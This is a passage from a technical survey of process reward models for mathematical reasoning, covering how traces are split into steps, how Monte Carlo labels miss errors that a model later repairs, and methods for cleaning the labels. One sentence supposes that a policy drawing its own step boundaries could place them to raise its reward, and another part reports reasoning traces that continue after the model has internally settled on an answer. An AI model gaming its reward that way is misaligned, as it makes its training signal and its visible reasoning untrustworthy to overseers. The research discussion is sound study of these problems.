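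Larger units can hide the mistake. Read as one unit, S2 to S5 start from the counts 50 and 33 and end with 67, the correct number of integers divisible by 2 or 3. This unit is correct if judged by its result, since it corrects its own mistake, but wrong under Yang and colleagues' rule that a new mistake always makes a step wrong.

The table shows their rules applied at three step sizes, assuming the model writes out the addition in S2 as its own sentence. It omits the bare "Wait", which contains no claim.

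| Size of unit | Labels in order | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | right, right, wrong, wrong, right, right, right | 71% |
| Step (S1 to S6) | right, wrong, wrong, right, right, right | 67% |
| Whole attempt (S1–S3, S4–S6) | wrong, right | 50% |

A selector that averages step labels would therefore score this trace anywhere from 0.50 to 0.71, although not a word of it has changed.

Right-or-wrong labels depend most on where the step boundaries fall. A value belongs to a point in the text, so moving the boundaries changes which points are measured but not the value at each point. With the values used earlier, treating S2 to S5 as one step gives an advantage of 0.97 − 0.72 = +0.25. This equals the sum of the four separate advantages, but the penalty for S2 and the reward for S4 are no longer visible. The state of the argument is similarly stable, since it is clean after S5 wherever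 the earlier boundaries lie.

Progress loses this stability when a threshold converts it back into right/wrong labels. Under the *GenPRM* rule, S2 fails because its success ratio of 0.69 is below 0.8. Suppose we split S2 into its two sentences, and the value after the addition is 0.60 because the policy will probably mistake the sum for the count. Each sentence then has a ratio of 0.83 and passes, so the rule misses the error.

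### Blank lines and full stops

*TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers divide model output and finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is. Definitions vary with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research. Some researchers split the output into tokens, sentences or paragraphs. Others prompt the model to write a special marker between thoughts, or have a model divide the finished text.

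Belkhiter and colleagues chose to split traces at blank lines, which they describe as the most widely adopted choice. Reasoning models put blank lines between thoughts without being prompted to, so the method needs no extra work, leaves the text unchanged and always gives the same steps for the same trace.

But blank lines also serve as layout. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, show a solution in which one step is just the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" and the next is the equation they introduce. A labeller has nothing to check in the first step and no explanation for the second. Xiong and colleagues also found that splitting long traces at blank lines produced more than 150 steps per trace for most open reasoning models, with about 30 tokens in each step.

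Wang and colleagues, who built *Reasoning Jury*, add that a blank line can fall in the middle of a piece of code, a derivation or a list of cases. They therefore split the text only where a blank line follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so a phrase like "we have:" stays with the equation after it. A model that uses single line breaks may still leave few places to split.

This pattern can also produce steps that are too long. Many models put no full stop after a displayed equation, so a derivation made up mostly of equations may become a single step. The jury's results don't show how often this happens, because the team scored the jury on the step boundaries that came with each benchmark.

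### Cue words

Words such as "Wait" show more reliably than layout where the reasoning changes direction. Qu and colleagues used them to divide traces into episodes, and Sarwar and colleagues used them to mark attempts. *ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed rules, designed to isolate redundant checking so that training could discourage it.

One method splits reasoning into steps using three lists of phrases. The first list has phrases that signal doubt or a new direction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and the method starts a new step wherever one occurs. The other two lists have phrases that continue the reasoning, such as "First" and "Now", and phrases that sum it up, such as "So" and "Therefore". The method starts a new step at these only if they follow a blank line.

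It then merges any segment shorter than a set length:

- A segment that opens with doubt joins the one after it, so it stays separate from the reasoning it questions.
- A summary joins the one before it.
- A continuation joins the one after it, unless that one opens with doubt, in which case it joins the one before.

If each step of the counting example is a short paragraph, these rules sensibly divide it into two units, a failed attempt (S1 to S3) and a repair (S4 to S6). But this division depends on the word "Wait". Without it, S4 would begin "From 1 to 12 this method gives 10", which has no opening cue, and the whole trace could become a single step. The rules also miss changes that the text doesn't announce, such as S5's new use of the 83.

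A method that relies on cue words also detects changes of direction where there are none. A model proving that √2 is not a fraction might write "But then p and q are both even". This sentence completes the proof, yet the method would class it as an expression of doubt because it begins with "But".

Even a correctly placed cut can produce a unit that a single label would misdescribe. Yang and colleagues print part of a trace about a chord AB that cuts off an arc of 120 degrees, with a point C on that arc. The model concludes that angle ACB is 60 degrees, writes "Wait, no", adds that the angle is not necessarily 60 degrees, and then returns to 60. The doubt was justified. An inscribed angle is half the arc opposite it, and since C lies on the 120-degree arc, the opposite arc is 240 degrees and the angle is 120. A cut before "Wait" puts the justified doubt in the same unit as the false confirmation,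 so a labeller would probably mark both wrong. Labelling each sentence would let them mark the doubt right and only the return to 60 wrong.

### Cuts made by a model

A language model can read for meaning, so several teams use one to divide the reasoning into steps. Xiong and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model three principles. Each step should serve a single purpose, its lines should form a continuous train of thought, and a new step should begin when the work enters a new phase, for example when it moves from solving an equation to checking the result. Under the third principle, S4 should start a new step with or without the word "Wait".

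The prompt also forbids any change to the text, because a model copying a long trace may improve it without saying so. If it corrected S2 while inserting the markers, the labeller would grade reasoning that the policy never wrote. Xiong and colleagues requested eight divisions of each solution and kept only those that reproduced the original exactly. This check catches altered text but not badly placed boundaries. Wang and colleagues decided against having a model divide long traces, partly because it may divide the same trace differently if asked twice.

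Yang and colleagues replaced all the line breaks with spaces before a model divided the traces into steps again, so the model could not just follow the original layout. They asked for steps that kept related ideas together and could stand alone, while limiting their number and length. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 of these traces, which taught it to reason at length and to separate its own steps.

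Xiong and colleagues also trained the model that writes the reasoning to mark its steps as it goes. Nobody then has to produce a divided copy afterwards, which could differ from the original. The training hardly changed accuracy on MATH500, which went from 44.2% to 44.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and stayed at 73.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for the smaller model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the larger one.

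These policies wrote short solutions, and were trained to mark steps using examples taken only from solutions with right answers. Xiong and colleagues expect the method to help more with long reasoning traces, but did not have the computing resources to test this. If step scores become rewards, a policy that draws its own boundaries could learn to place them where they increase its reward, for instance by keeping each mistake in the same step as its correction.

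The resulting steps differ greatly in size. Xiong and colleagues report the first figure below directly. Each of the others is the average trace length divided by the average number of steps per trace.

| Text and method of splitting | Tokens per step |
|---|---|
| Open reasoning models, blank lines (Xiong and colleagues) | about 30 |
| Short solutions from a 7B model, blank lines (Xiong and colleagues) | about 74 |
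| Short solutions from a 7B model, its own marks (Xiong and colleagues) | about 113 |
| Long traces on AIME problems, the model's own steps (Yang and colleagues) | about 500 |

Accuracy per step therefore means something different in each of these settings. A 500-token step is long enough to include the entire counting example, and the AIME traces contain about one reflection word for every two steps.

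Another approach uses signals from inside the model. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) divides a trace where the model has low confidence in the next token. This has some appeal because the reasoning could have gone another way at those points, but Belkhiter and colleagues object that the method often separates equations that belong together. It also needs the model's probabilities, so it can't be used when only the text is available.

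### Experiments that vary the split

A rough split would be enough if PRM scores hardly changed with the boundaries. Yang and colleagues tested this with traces from a small reasoning model on AIME 2024. For each problem, they chose ten traces, at most two of them with the right answer, and had a PRM pick one. They divided the traces in two ways, first at reflection words, merging short segments, and then at blank lines.

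| PRM | Reflection words | Blank lines |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' PRM | 0.533 | 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.367 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.267 | 0.300 |

No PRM's score changed by more than one of the 30 problems. All of them beat a random pick, which would be right at most 20% of the time. Yang and colleagues' PRM kept its lead under two splitting methods that its training had not used.

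This is fair evidence that a rough split is enough for choosing among finished answers. But it shows little about the labels on individual steps, because the ranking again uses only the last step's score, and every way of splitting a trace ends at the same place. The PRM could have scored the earlier steps quite differently under the two methods without changing which answer was chosen.

Xiong and colleagues ran an experiment that depends more on the earlier steps. Their judge, StepWiser, writes an analysis of a step before calling it right or wrong. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward when its verdict matches a Monte Carlo label from 16 completions. They compared it with a judge that gives its verdict directly and learns by ordinary fine-tuning. They trained the judges on steps cut at blank lines and on steps the policy had marked, using two kinds of label. The scores are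 for 1.5-billion-parameter judges on ProcessBench.

| Judge | A step counts as good if | Blank lines | Policy's own marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, fine-tuning | any completion succeeds | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Direct verdict, fine-tuning | the success rate holds up | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Written analysis, reinforcement learning | any completion succeeds | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Written analysis, reinforcement learning | the success rate holds up | 31.0 | 36.2 |

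The split made almost no difference to the fine-tuned judges but raised the others' scores by four or five points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to uninformative steps. Another reason may be that these judges write an analysis, and a step like "we have:" contains little to analyse. With the second kind of label, the gain was 0.6 points on grade-school problems and 9 points on Olympiad problems.

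Some of the gain may come from a better match with the test. A language model also divided the solutions in ProcessBench, so the benchmark's steps probably resemble the policy's own steps more than they resemble fragments between blank lines. Still, the experiment shows that the way a solution is split can affect how well a judge locates an error. It doesn't show which step size is best, because it compares only two splits, which differ in coherence as well as length.

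### When a rough split is enough

A rough split is easiest to justify when the result depends on many steps together. Belkhiter and colleagues split the reasoning at blank lines and classify each step by what it does, such as recalling a definition or verifying a result. They stop the model once the running share of steps that build the answer, rather than check or conclude, falls below a threshold. This reduced token use by 20% to 50% on standard benchmarks at comparable accuracy. A misplaced boundary in the middle of a check adds one step to a count, which rarely changes the outcome.

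Badly placed boundaries do more harm in search, because search acts on one step at a time. Xiong and colleagues had StepWiser judge each step as the policy wrote it. If StepWiser rejected a step, the policy discarded it and tried again, up to five times. With labels based on the change in success rate, this raised accuracy on MATH500 from 44.7% to 51.9% for the smaller model and from 73.3% to 79.0% for the larger one. In the counting example, a boundary after S2 would let the judge remove the false count immediately. If the first boundary came after S5, the model would already have repaired the mistake, and a strict judge might discard the repair along with the mistake.

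Larger steps take less computation to label because there are fewer of them. In the comparison above, using the policy's own marks reduced the number of steps to label from 5.5 million to 3.5 million. Even with the policy's own, larger steps, labelling the training data for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 14 days on eight A100 processors. The difference would be greater for a reasoning model. At 16 completions per step, a trace with 150 steps needs 2,400 completions, whereas one with 26 steps needs 416, and each completion may be thousands of tokens long.

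Larger steps save money, but they make credit less precise and so lose some of the detail that step labels are supposed to add. If S2 to S5 form one step with an advantage of +0.25, and every token in a step gets the same credit, training reinforces the false count as strongly as the sentence that points out the error. If the whole trace is one step, the credit is the same as under an outcome reward.

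At least for finding errors, a label need not cover a whole step. The judges in *Reasoning Jury* also quote the passage at fault. In S2, that passage would be "So 83 are divisible by 2 or 3" whether each step was a sentence or a whole attempt. Anyone who trains on such a label must still decide how much of the surrounding text to penalize.

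## How Monte Carlo labels treat a wrong step that the model can repair

Monte Carlo labels need no judge, but they work best when a wrong step ruins every completion that follows it. If the model can repair the mistake, some completions succeed, and the wrong step may get the same label as a correct one.

### Hard labels and soft labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure this, a model called the completer reads the problem and the solution up to that step, then writes K continuations. A program compares their final answers with the answer key and produces one of two labels:

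- The hard label is "correct" if any of the K completions reaches the right answer and "incorrect" if none does.
- The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer.

The soft label directly estimates the value after the step. The team trained its PRM on hard labels, mainly for convenience. It sampled eight completions per step from a 7-billion-parameter completer, on about 440,000 solutions to grade-school and competition problems.

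The PRM was more useful than an outcome reward model. It picked a right answer for 47.0% of MATH500 problems when choosing among 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter model, compared with 45.3% for the outcome reward model. As a reward in reinforcement learning, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%, while the outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%.

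The team also compared the labels with human judgments of 160 steps from grade-school solutions. With four completions per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. More completions made them less accurate, which the team attributes to wrong steps that were labelled correct. The soft labels moved closer to the human ones as the number of completions grew.

### Why better repairs hide more mistakes

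A short calculation accounts for that decline. Each completion fails with probability 1 − V, where V is the completer's chance of success after the step. If the completions are independent, all K fail with probability (1 − V)ᴷ, so:

P(hard label is "correct") = 1 − (1 − V)ᴷ

The formula doesn't contain the truth of the step. It gives the following chances of a "correct" label.

| Chance of success after the step | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 32 |
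|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The better a model is at repairing errors, the fewer of them its hard labels detect. With eight completions, the label misses a wrong step 34% of the time if the model recovers from it in one attempt out of 20, and 90% of the time if it recovers in one out of four. If the model recovers in 60% of its attempts, the label almost always misses the mistake.

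If a step is right but the problem is so hard that the model succeeds only 5% of the time, the step is labelled "incorrect" 66% of the time. Sampling more completions reduces this error but makes it more likely that a wrong step is labelled "correct" because the model repaired it.

In the counting example, S2 has a value of 0.50 and S3 a value of 0.45. With eight completions, S2 gets a "correct" label 99.6% of the time and S3 99.2% of the time. All six steps will almost certainly be labelled correct, so the repair gets the credit it would not get under the first-error convention, but the labels don't show the mistake. Soft labels would show the drop in value after S2.

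A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. If a step needs four successes out of eight, S2 still passes 64% of the time, while a right step with a value of 0.25 fails 89% of the time. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested thresholds from one-eighth to seven-eighths. As the threshold rose, the PRMs got worse at both choosing answers and finding errors, so the paper recommends counting a step as correct if any completion succeeds.

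The released Math-Shepherd PRM accepted only 27% of the solutions with corrected mistakes in Yang and colleagues' test, which seems odd because its training labels should mark a mistake as correct if a model can repair it. The completer used to produce those labels may have been unable to repair many mistakes, since it was a small model trained on sequences of at most 512 tokens. But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because another PRM fine-tuned on the same data approved 99% of the correct steps in Yang and colleagues' step-level test.

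### A binary search that can miss the first error

Sampling completions after every step takes a lot of compute. Luo, Liu and colleagues reduced the amount needed with OmegaPRM, a method that looks for the first error by binary search (*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, 2024). It samples eight completions from the middle of a solution. If any reaches the correct answer, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second. If none does, it searches the first half. It repeats this until only one step remains, so a solution with 16 steps needs about four tests instead of 16.

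The search depends on success being possible after every step before the first error and impossible from then on. Luo and colleagues state that they assume no false positives or negatives. A trace that corrects itself may not fit this pattern even if every test is accurate.

Suppose a 16-step trace makes a mistake in step 3 from which no sampled completion recovers. The trace itself corrects the mistake in step 6. It makes a new mistake in step 13, never corrects it, and ends with a wrong answer. The search proceeds as follows.

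| Test | Completions sampled after | Any success? | Where the search looks next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 8 | yes | steps 9–16 |
| 2 | step 12 | yes | steps 13–16 |
| 3 | step 14 | no | steps 13–14 |
| 4 | step 13 | no | reports step 13 as the first error |

The search never tests step 3. Labelling every step separately would have taken four times as much computation here, but it would have shown that no completion succeeded after step 3, 4 or 5.

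Bad luck can also send the search in the wrong direction. If the first eight steps are right but each completion from there has only a 0.05 chance of success, all eight completions fail 66% of the time. The search then looks for an error in the first half, where there is none, and never returns to the second half.

To reduce both kinds of error, Luo and colleagues removed questions that were too easy or too hard for the model. They report that OmegaPRM produced 75 times as many labels as step-by-step sampling with the same amount of computation. With 64 solutions per problem from a Gemini Pro model, a vote weighted by their PRM gave the right answer on 69.4% of MATH500 problems, compared with 67.6% for a PRM trained on PRM800K and 67.2% for an unweighted vote. So the labels helped select correct answers, but the comparison doesn't show how often the search found the true first error.

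### How Monte Carlo labels compare with other labels

Yang and colleagues measured how much the labels depend on the completer. They fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same long traces and used each to label the steps of 1,000 solutions. The hard labels agreed on 79% of the steps, and agreement fell as the solutions got longer. If the labels are meant to show whether a step is correct, one of the two completers must be wrong on each of the 21% of steps where they disagree, so their error rates must average at least 10.5%.

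Labelling about a million steps with eight completions each took some 23,040 hours on A100 processors, or four months with eight running at once. The team then trained one PRM on these labels and another on o1's judgments of the same solutions. Each PRM chose among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, first with solutions generated by the Qwen model that had supplied the completions, then with solutions generated by the Llama model.

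| Model that wrote the solutions | Monte Carlo labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.760 | 0.786 |
| Llama | 0.436 | 0.518 |

The judge labels did better in both cases, with a much larger lead on the Llama solutions. That fits the idea that Monte Carlo labels partly reflect the completer and so transfer less well to another model. However, o1 is much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter completer and also saw the answer key, so we can't tell whether the lead came from the kind of label or from these advantages. As in the team's other selection tests, the choice of solution also depended only on the last step's score, which both methods tie to the final answer.

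Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared PRMs trained on labels from three sources. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions by Monte Carlo sampling and with a 72-billion-parameter judge, and also used the Math-Shepherd data and the human labels in PRM800K. The table gives each PRM's average accuracy on seven benchmarks when choosing among eight answers, and its score on ProcessBench, which tests whether it can find the first error.

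| Training labels | Samples | Best of 8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The human labels were the smallest set but the best for finding errors. The order of the last three rows for finding errors is reversed for choosing answers. However, the differences in choosing answers are small, and none of the four PRMs beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2.

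Monte Carlo labels are weak mainly on hard problems. On grade-school problems, the Qwen version scored 74.0, better than the 68.2 for human labels. On the hardest set, it scored 19.8, compared with 44.3 for human labels. It found only 12% of the first errors in that set and rejected almost half of the solutions without errors. The formula predicts both kinds of failure, but not how often each occurs.

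Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the fact that choosing among answers rewards a right answer even when the reasoning is faulty. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four problem sets, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels. Since the answers were right, some of these errors must have been harmless or corrected later, and sampled completions are least likely to reveal errors of that kind.

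### Attempts to clean the labels

One remedy is to check the Monte Carlo labels against a judge's. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the two agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, but it only matched one trained on all the judge's labels. Filtering therefore reduced the training data needed but did not clearly improve on using the judge's labels alone. The same method applied to three million samples produced Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

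This filter discards many of the examples that matter for self-correction. In the counting example, a good judge would place the first error at S2, but the Monte Carlo labels would almost certainly show no error, so the filter would discard the solution. A PRM trained on the remaining solutions is therefore trained on few mistakes that a model can repair. When Yang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on self-correcting solutions, it scored many wrong steps as correct. This is consistent with the gap in its training, though other causes are possible.

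*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the labels instead of discarding solutions. A language model checks whether each successful completion explicitly revises the step under test. If it does, the completion counts as a failure for that step. Completions that reach 33 through S4 would no longer count in favour of S2.

This correction depends on catching nearly every repair, because a hard label marks a step correct after a single success. Suppose half of all completions from S2 succeed, each by repairing the mistake, and the checker recognises 90% of the repairs. Each completion then has a 0.05 chance of being wrongly counted as a success. With eight completions, S2 still counts as correct 34% of the time. That is much lower than the 99.6% without the checker, but a model that often makes repairs silently, as in S5, would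 raise the figure again.

The measured improvement in the labels was smaller. For the completer that produced the training data, agreement with human labels on PRM800K rose from 66.5% to 69.3% of steps. Agreement never exceeded 71% with any of the completers and checkers that Xie and colleagues tried.

The second part of their method addresses the remaining errors, especially right steps labelled "incorrect". After a first round of training, the PRM rescores its own training data. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and the team trains the PRM again. They did this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1.

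The average ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the checked labels and 57.4 after the repeated training. The repeated training depends on the assumption that few labels are wrong by this stage, so a strong disagreement between the PRM and a label probably means the label is wrong. Agreement of about 70% with human labels makes that assumption questionable, but the ProcessBench results suggest that the process worked anyway. The final PRM was only slightly better than a majority vote at choosing from eight answers, averaging 75.9% compared with 75.8%.

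To study where labelling errors come from, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, had four completers label ProcessBench and compared the first error each one found with the human label. Cases where a completer reported the first error too early were concentrated on questions it rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen models, cases where the report came too late were concentrated on questions the completer usually solved. They explain that a capable completer repairs the first mistake and fails only after more mistakes accumulate. When the completer was confident, it usually reported the error only a little late.

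Their method uses this pattern in three ways:

- It uses only questions that the model solves often enough, and accepts solutions with right answers as entirely correct.
- It samples completions only for solutions with wrong answers, and gives soft labels to the two steps before the apparent first error, in case the true error was slightly earlier.
- It divides each of these soft labels by the completer's success rate on the whole question, up to a maximum of 1. A step with a 40% success rate on a question that the model solves 80% of the time therefore gets 0.5.

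The resulting PRM scored 59.1 on ProcessBench. Ding and colleagues report a gain of 39.2 points over an untrained model prompted to act as a critic. The same base model trained on Math-Shepherd data scored 28.9, so the gain over ordinary Monte Carlo labels is about 30 points. An earlier version, with labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter model at about 6% of the usual cost, scored 56.8.

The first rule makes *SCAN* poorly suited to long traces that correct themselves. *SCAN* would accept the whole counting example as correct, including S2 and S3, without sampling any completions. Ding and colleagues found few hidden errors among such solutions when the model was confident, but their evidence comes from ProcessBench, not from traces full of abandoned attempts.

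The next table compares these remedies on ProcessBench, using PRMs of the same size. The last two columns are for the hardest of the four problem sets, and show how often each PRM located the error in a flawed solution and how often it accepted a correct one.

| Training labels | Average score | Errors located, hardest set | Correct solutions accepted, hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Xie and colleagues) | 30.4 | 12.9% | 54.6% |
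| With repairs checked | 44.3 | 20.8% | 55.7% |
| With repeated training as well | 57.4 | 32.9% | 61.9% |
| Ding and colleagues' method | 59.1 | 37.8% | 53.1% |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Agreement with a judge, full data | 73.5 | 55.2% | 83.0% |

When labels are cleaned without a judge that assesses every step, PRMs trained on them locate errors about as well as PRMs trained on human labels, but they still reject 38% to 47% of the correct solutions to the hardest problems. The remedies have reduced missed mistakes more than false alarms. ProcessBench tests only whether a PRM finds the first error, so none of these scores measures whether it recognises a repair.

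### Whether the labels are noisy or only misread

Supporters of progress rewards could reply that most of these errors come from reading the labels as marks of correctness. If a completer recovers from S2 half the time, the mistake isn't fatal for that model, and the label correctly reflects this. When two completers produce different labels, both labels may be accurate, because each estimates a different model's chance of reaching the right answer. Reading the labels as chances of success is also close to the original definition, since *Math-Shepherd* defines a step's quality by its potential rather than its truth.

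One of Zhang and colleagues' findings supports the reply. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels chose answers much better when solutions were ranked by the last step's score than by the lowest score or the product of all scores. For PRMs trained on human or judge labels, the reverse was true. This makes sense if the scores are values. In the counting example, the values multiply to about 0.14, even though the finished trace has reached the right answer. The last value, 1.00, already takes the whole trace into account.

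The reply works better for soft labels than for hard ones. A hard label estimates the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. That chance is also a kind of value, but it is nearly the same for S2 and S4 when K is 8. Experiments comparing the two kinds of label have had conflicting results. In Luo and colleagues' test, a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference until they filtered their data, after which hard labels did clearly better.

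Soft labels are right on average but imprecise. With eight completions per step, the measured drop in the chance of success at S2 has a standard error of 0.24, which is larger than the true drop of 0.22. Reducing the standard error to half the true drop would take about 37 completions per step. For the strong model mentioned earlier, whose chance of success falls only from 0.99 to 0.98 at S2, it would take about 1,200. Training a PRM on many similar steps can average out much of this noise, so individual labels need not be that precise.

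A PRM may still learn the values badly. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that a PRM's scores approximated the chance of success poorly and became less reliable deeper into the reasoning. Tree search guided by those scores used more compute than choosing among complete answers but did no better. Poor predictions don't prove that the labels were bad, but defending Monte Carlo labels as values requires a PRM that predicts those values well.

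Accepting this reply also means giving up on locating errors, which many people want a PRM to do. Jia and colleagues object that a label based on later success makes the mistake hard to find. They therefore discarded the Monte Carlo labels when they trained their own PRM on the Math-Shepherd solutions, and used only whether each final answer was right.

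## Whether corrected mistakes help, hurt or do nothing

A labeller should decide whether to penalise a mistake that the model later corrects by how the mistake affected the model's chance of finding the answer. A penalty would be counterproductive if the mistake helped, and makes sense if it hurt. If the mistake had no effect, the label matters little.

ProcessBench includes flawed solutions with right answers, which shows that successful traces can contain mistakes. It does not show that the mistakes contribute to the success, because a trace can succeed despite them. It also does not show that training on such traces teaches a model to recover, because a model can learn to write text that looks like recovery without recovering more often.

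In the counting example, the model's chance of success was higher after S4 (0.90) than before the mistake (0.72). But the gain came from testing the method on the numbers 1 to 12, which the model could have done without making the mistake. The mistake helped only if the model would not have run the test otherwise.

### What an early mistake costs

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems from two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, then stopped the model there and had it answer. If that answer was wrong, they counted the first step as wrong. For the smaller model, a wrong first step lowered the accuracy of the full trace by an average of 40%. The drop was 43% on problems the model rarely solved and 33% on problems it usually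 solved.

Hard problems produce both bad first steps and wrong final answers, so some of this drop is due to the difficulty of the problems rather than the bad first steps. Grouping the problems by difficulty removes only part of that effect, because problems within a group still differ in difficulty. The test can also count a correct first step as wrong, because a model forced to answer with half the solution left to write will often guess wrongly.

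Liao and colleagues also changed the text directly. They took the written solution from a correct response, removed the sentences that stated the final answer, and put the rest at the start of the model's thinking, followed by "Alternatively". In a corrupted version, they changed the right answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The table gives the final accuracy.

| Model | Start with the right number | Start with the wrong number |
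|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

This is good evidence that a false number in the trace can mislead a model, even when the reasoning around it is sound. But it overstates how much an ordinary mistake hurts, because the comparison is with a model that starts from a nearly complete, correct solution. On the same team's benchmark of questions with faulty first steps, eight open reasoning models lost at most 11.4%.

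Qwen3-8B recovered from the wrong number more often than the DeepSeek model did. It wrote about 8,100 more tokens after that number, while the DeepSeek model wrote about 1,100. But Qwen3-8B wrote nearly as much after the right number, and then ended with a wrong answer 29% of the time. Rechecking may have corrected some bad starts but also led to wrong answers after some good ones.

### Abandoned branches as a warning sign

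A mistake does more harm if the model follows it for longer. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) measured this with the failed-step fraction, the number of steps in abandoned attempts divided by the total number of steps. The fraction for the counting example is 2/6, or 0.33, because the model abandons S2 and S3.

They collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, on 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew each trace as a graph and marked the abandoned steps. To control for difficulty, they subtracted each question's average from both the failed-step fraction and the correctness of the answer, so that they compared only traces for the same question. In all ten models and both subjects, traces with a smaller failed-step fraction more often reached the right answer. Shorter traces and traces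 with less reviewing also did better in most models, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on mathematics when it reviewed more.

Feng and colleagues also used the fraction to pick answers. For each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, they sampled 64 traces and chose the one with the smallest fraction, which improved accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random choice. They treat this as causal evidence, but choosing among finished traces changes nothing inside them, so the result confirms only that the fraction predicts success. A model that starts with a poor plan will probably abandon more attempts and also fail more often, in which case the poor plan explains both. The fraction is also an unreliable measure of mistakes, since it includes sensible ideas that lead nowhere and leaves out wrong steps that the model never notices.

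### Checks that leave the answer as it was

If mistakes are harmless because models catch them, the text in which models check their answers should often change those answers. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *First Try Matters*, using 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models (7 to 685 billion parameters) on five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to find every line that offered a candidate answer, and counted the text between two candidates as a reflection. In the counting example, the candidates are 17 and 33, so S4 to S6 form a reflection that replaces a wrong answer with a right one.

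Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and generally less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would be more useful.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most reflections come after a right answer, when there is nothing to fix. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Reflection therefore lowered the error rate from 19.1% to 15.3%, removing about a fifth of the errors, and used 30% of the tokens. On AIME 2025 it removed about a sixth of the errors. Part of the difference may come from the small model that detected candidate answers, since it could have stopped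 some traces too early.

The study also leaves out every mistake that a model corrects before it offers any answer. These corrections may be more common than those made after an answer. In the traces that Lee and colleagues annotated for *ReasoningFlow*, models checked a recent step about three times as often as they checked a final answer.

Other evidence suggests that a model may write part of its trace after settling on its answer internally. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine open models on seven benchmarks. After each step they applied the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's internal state into probabilities for possible next words. They treated the model as committed once the right answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the trace had stated the answer yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

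The team's detectors found about 168,000 mismatches, and 58% of them were steps where the internal signal had stopped changing while deliberation continued in the trace. Replacing the text of such steps changed final accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so a false statement there would neither help nor hurt.

The 58% is a share of the mismatches, not of all steps. It was lowest, at 37%, for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and highest, at 75%, for Qwen3.5-9B. The signal tracks only the right answer, so it can't show a model settling on a wrong one, as the model in the counting example seems to do at S3.

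### Deleting a branch or replacing a sentence

Removing a mistake and letting the model continue is a better test of what the mistake did. Feng and colleagues took 80 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, all with wrong final answers, and located an abandoned branch in each. They cut the trace off after the branch and had the model continue eight times from each of three versions: with the branch left in, with it deleted, and with it replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

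| Model and branch | Branch left in | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first abandoned branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last abandoned branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
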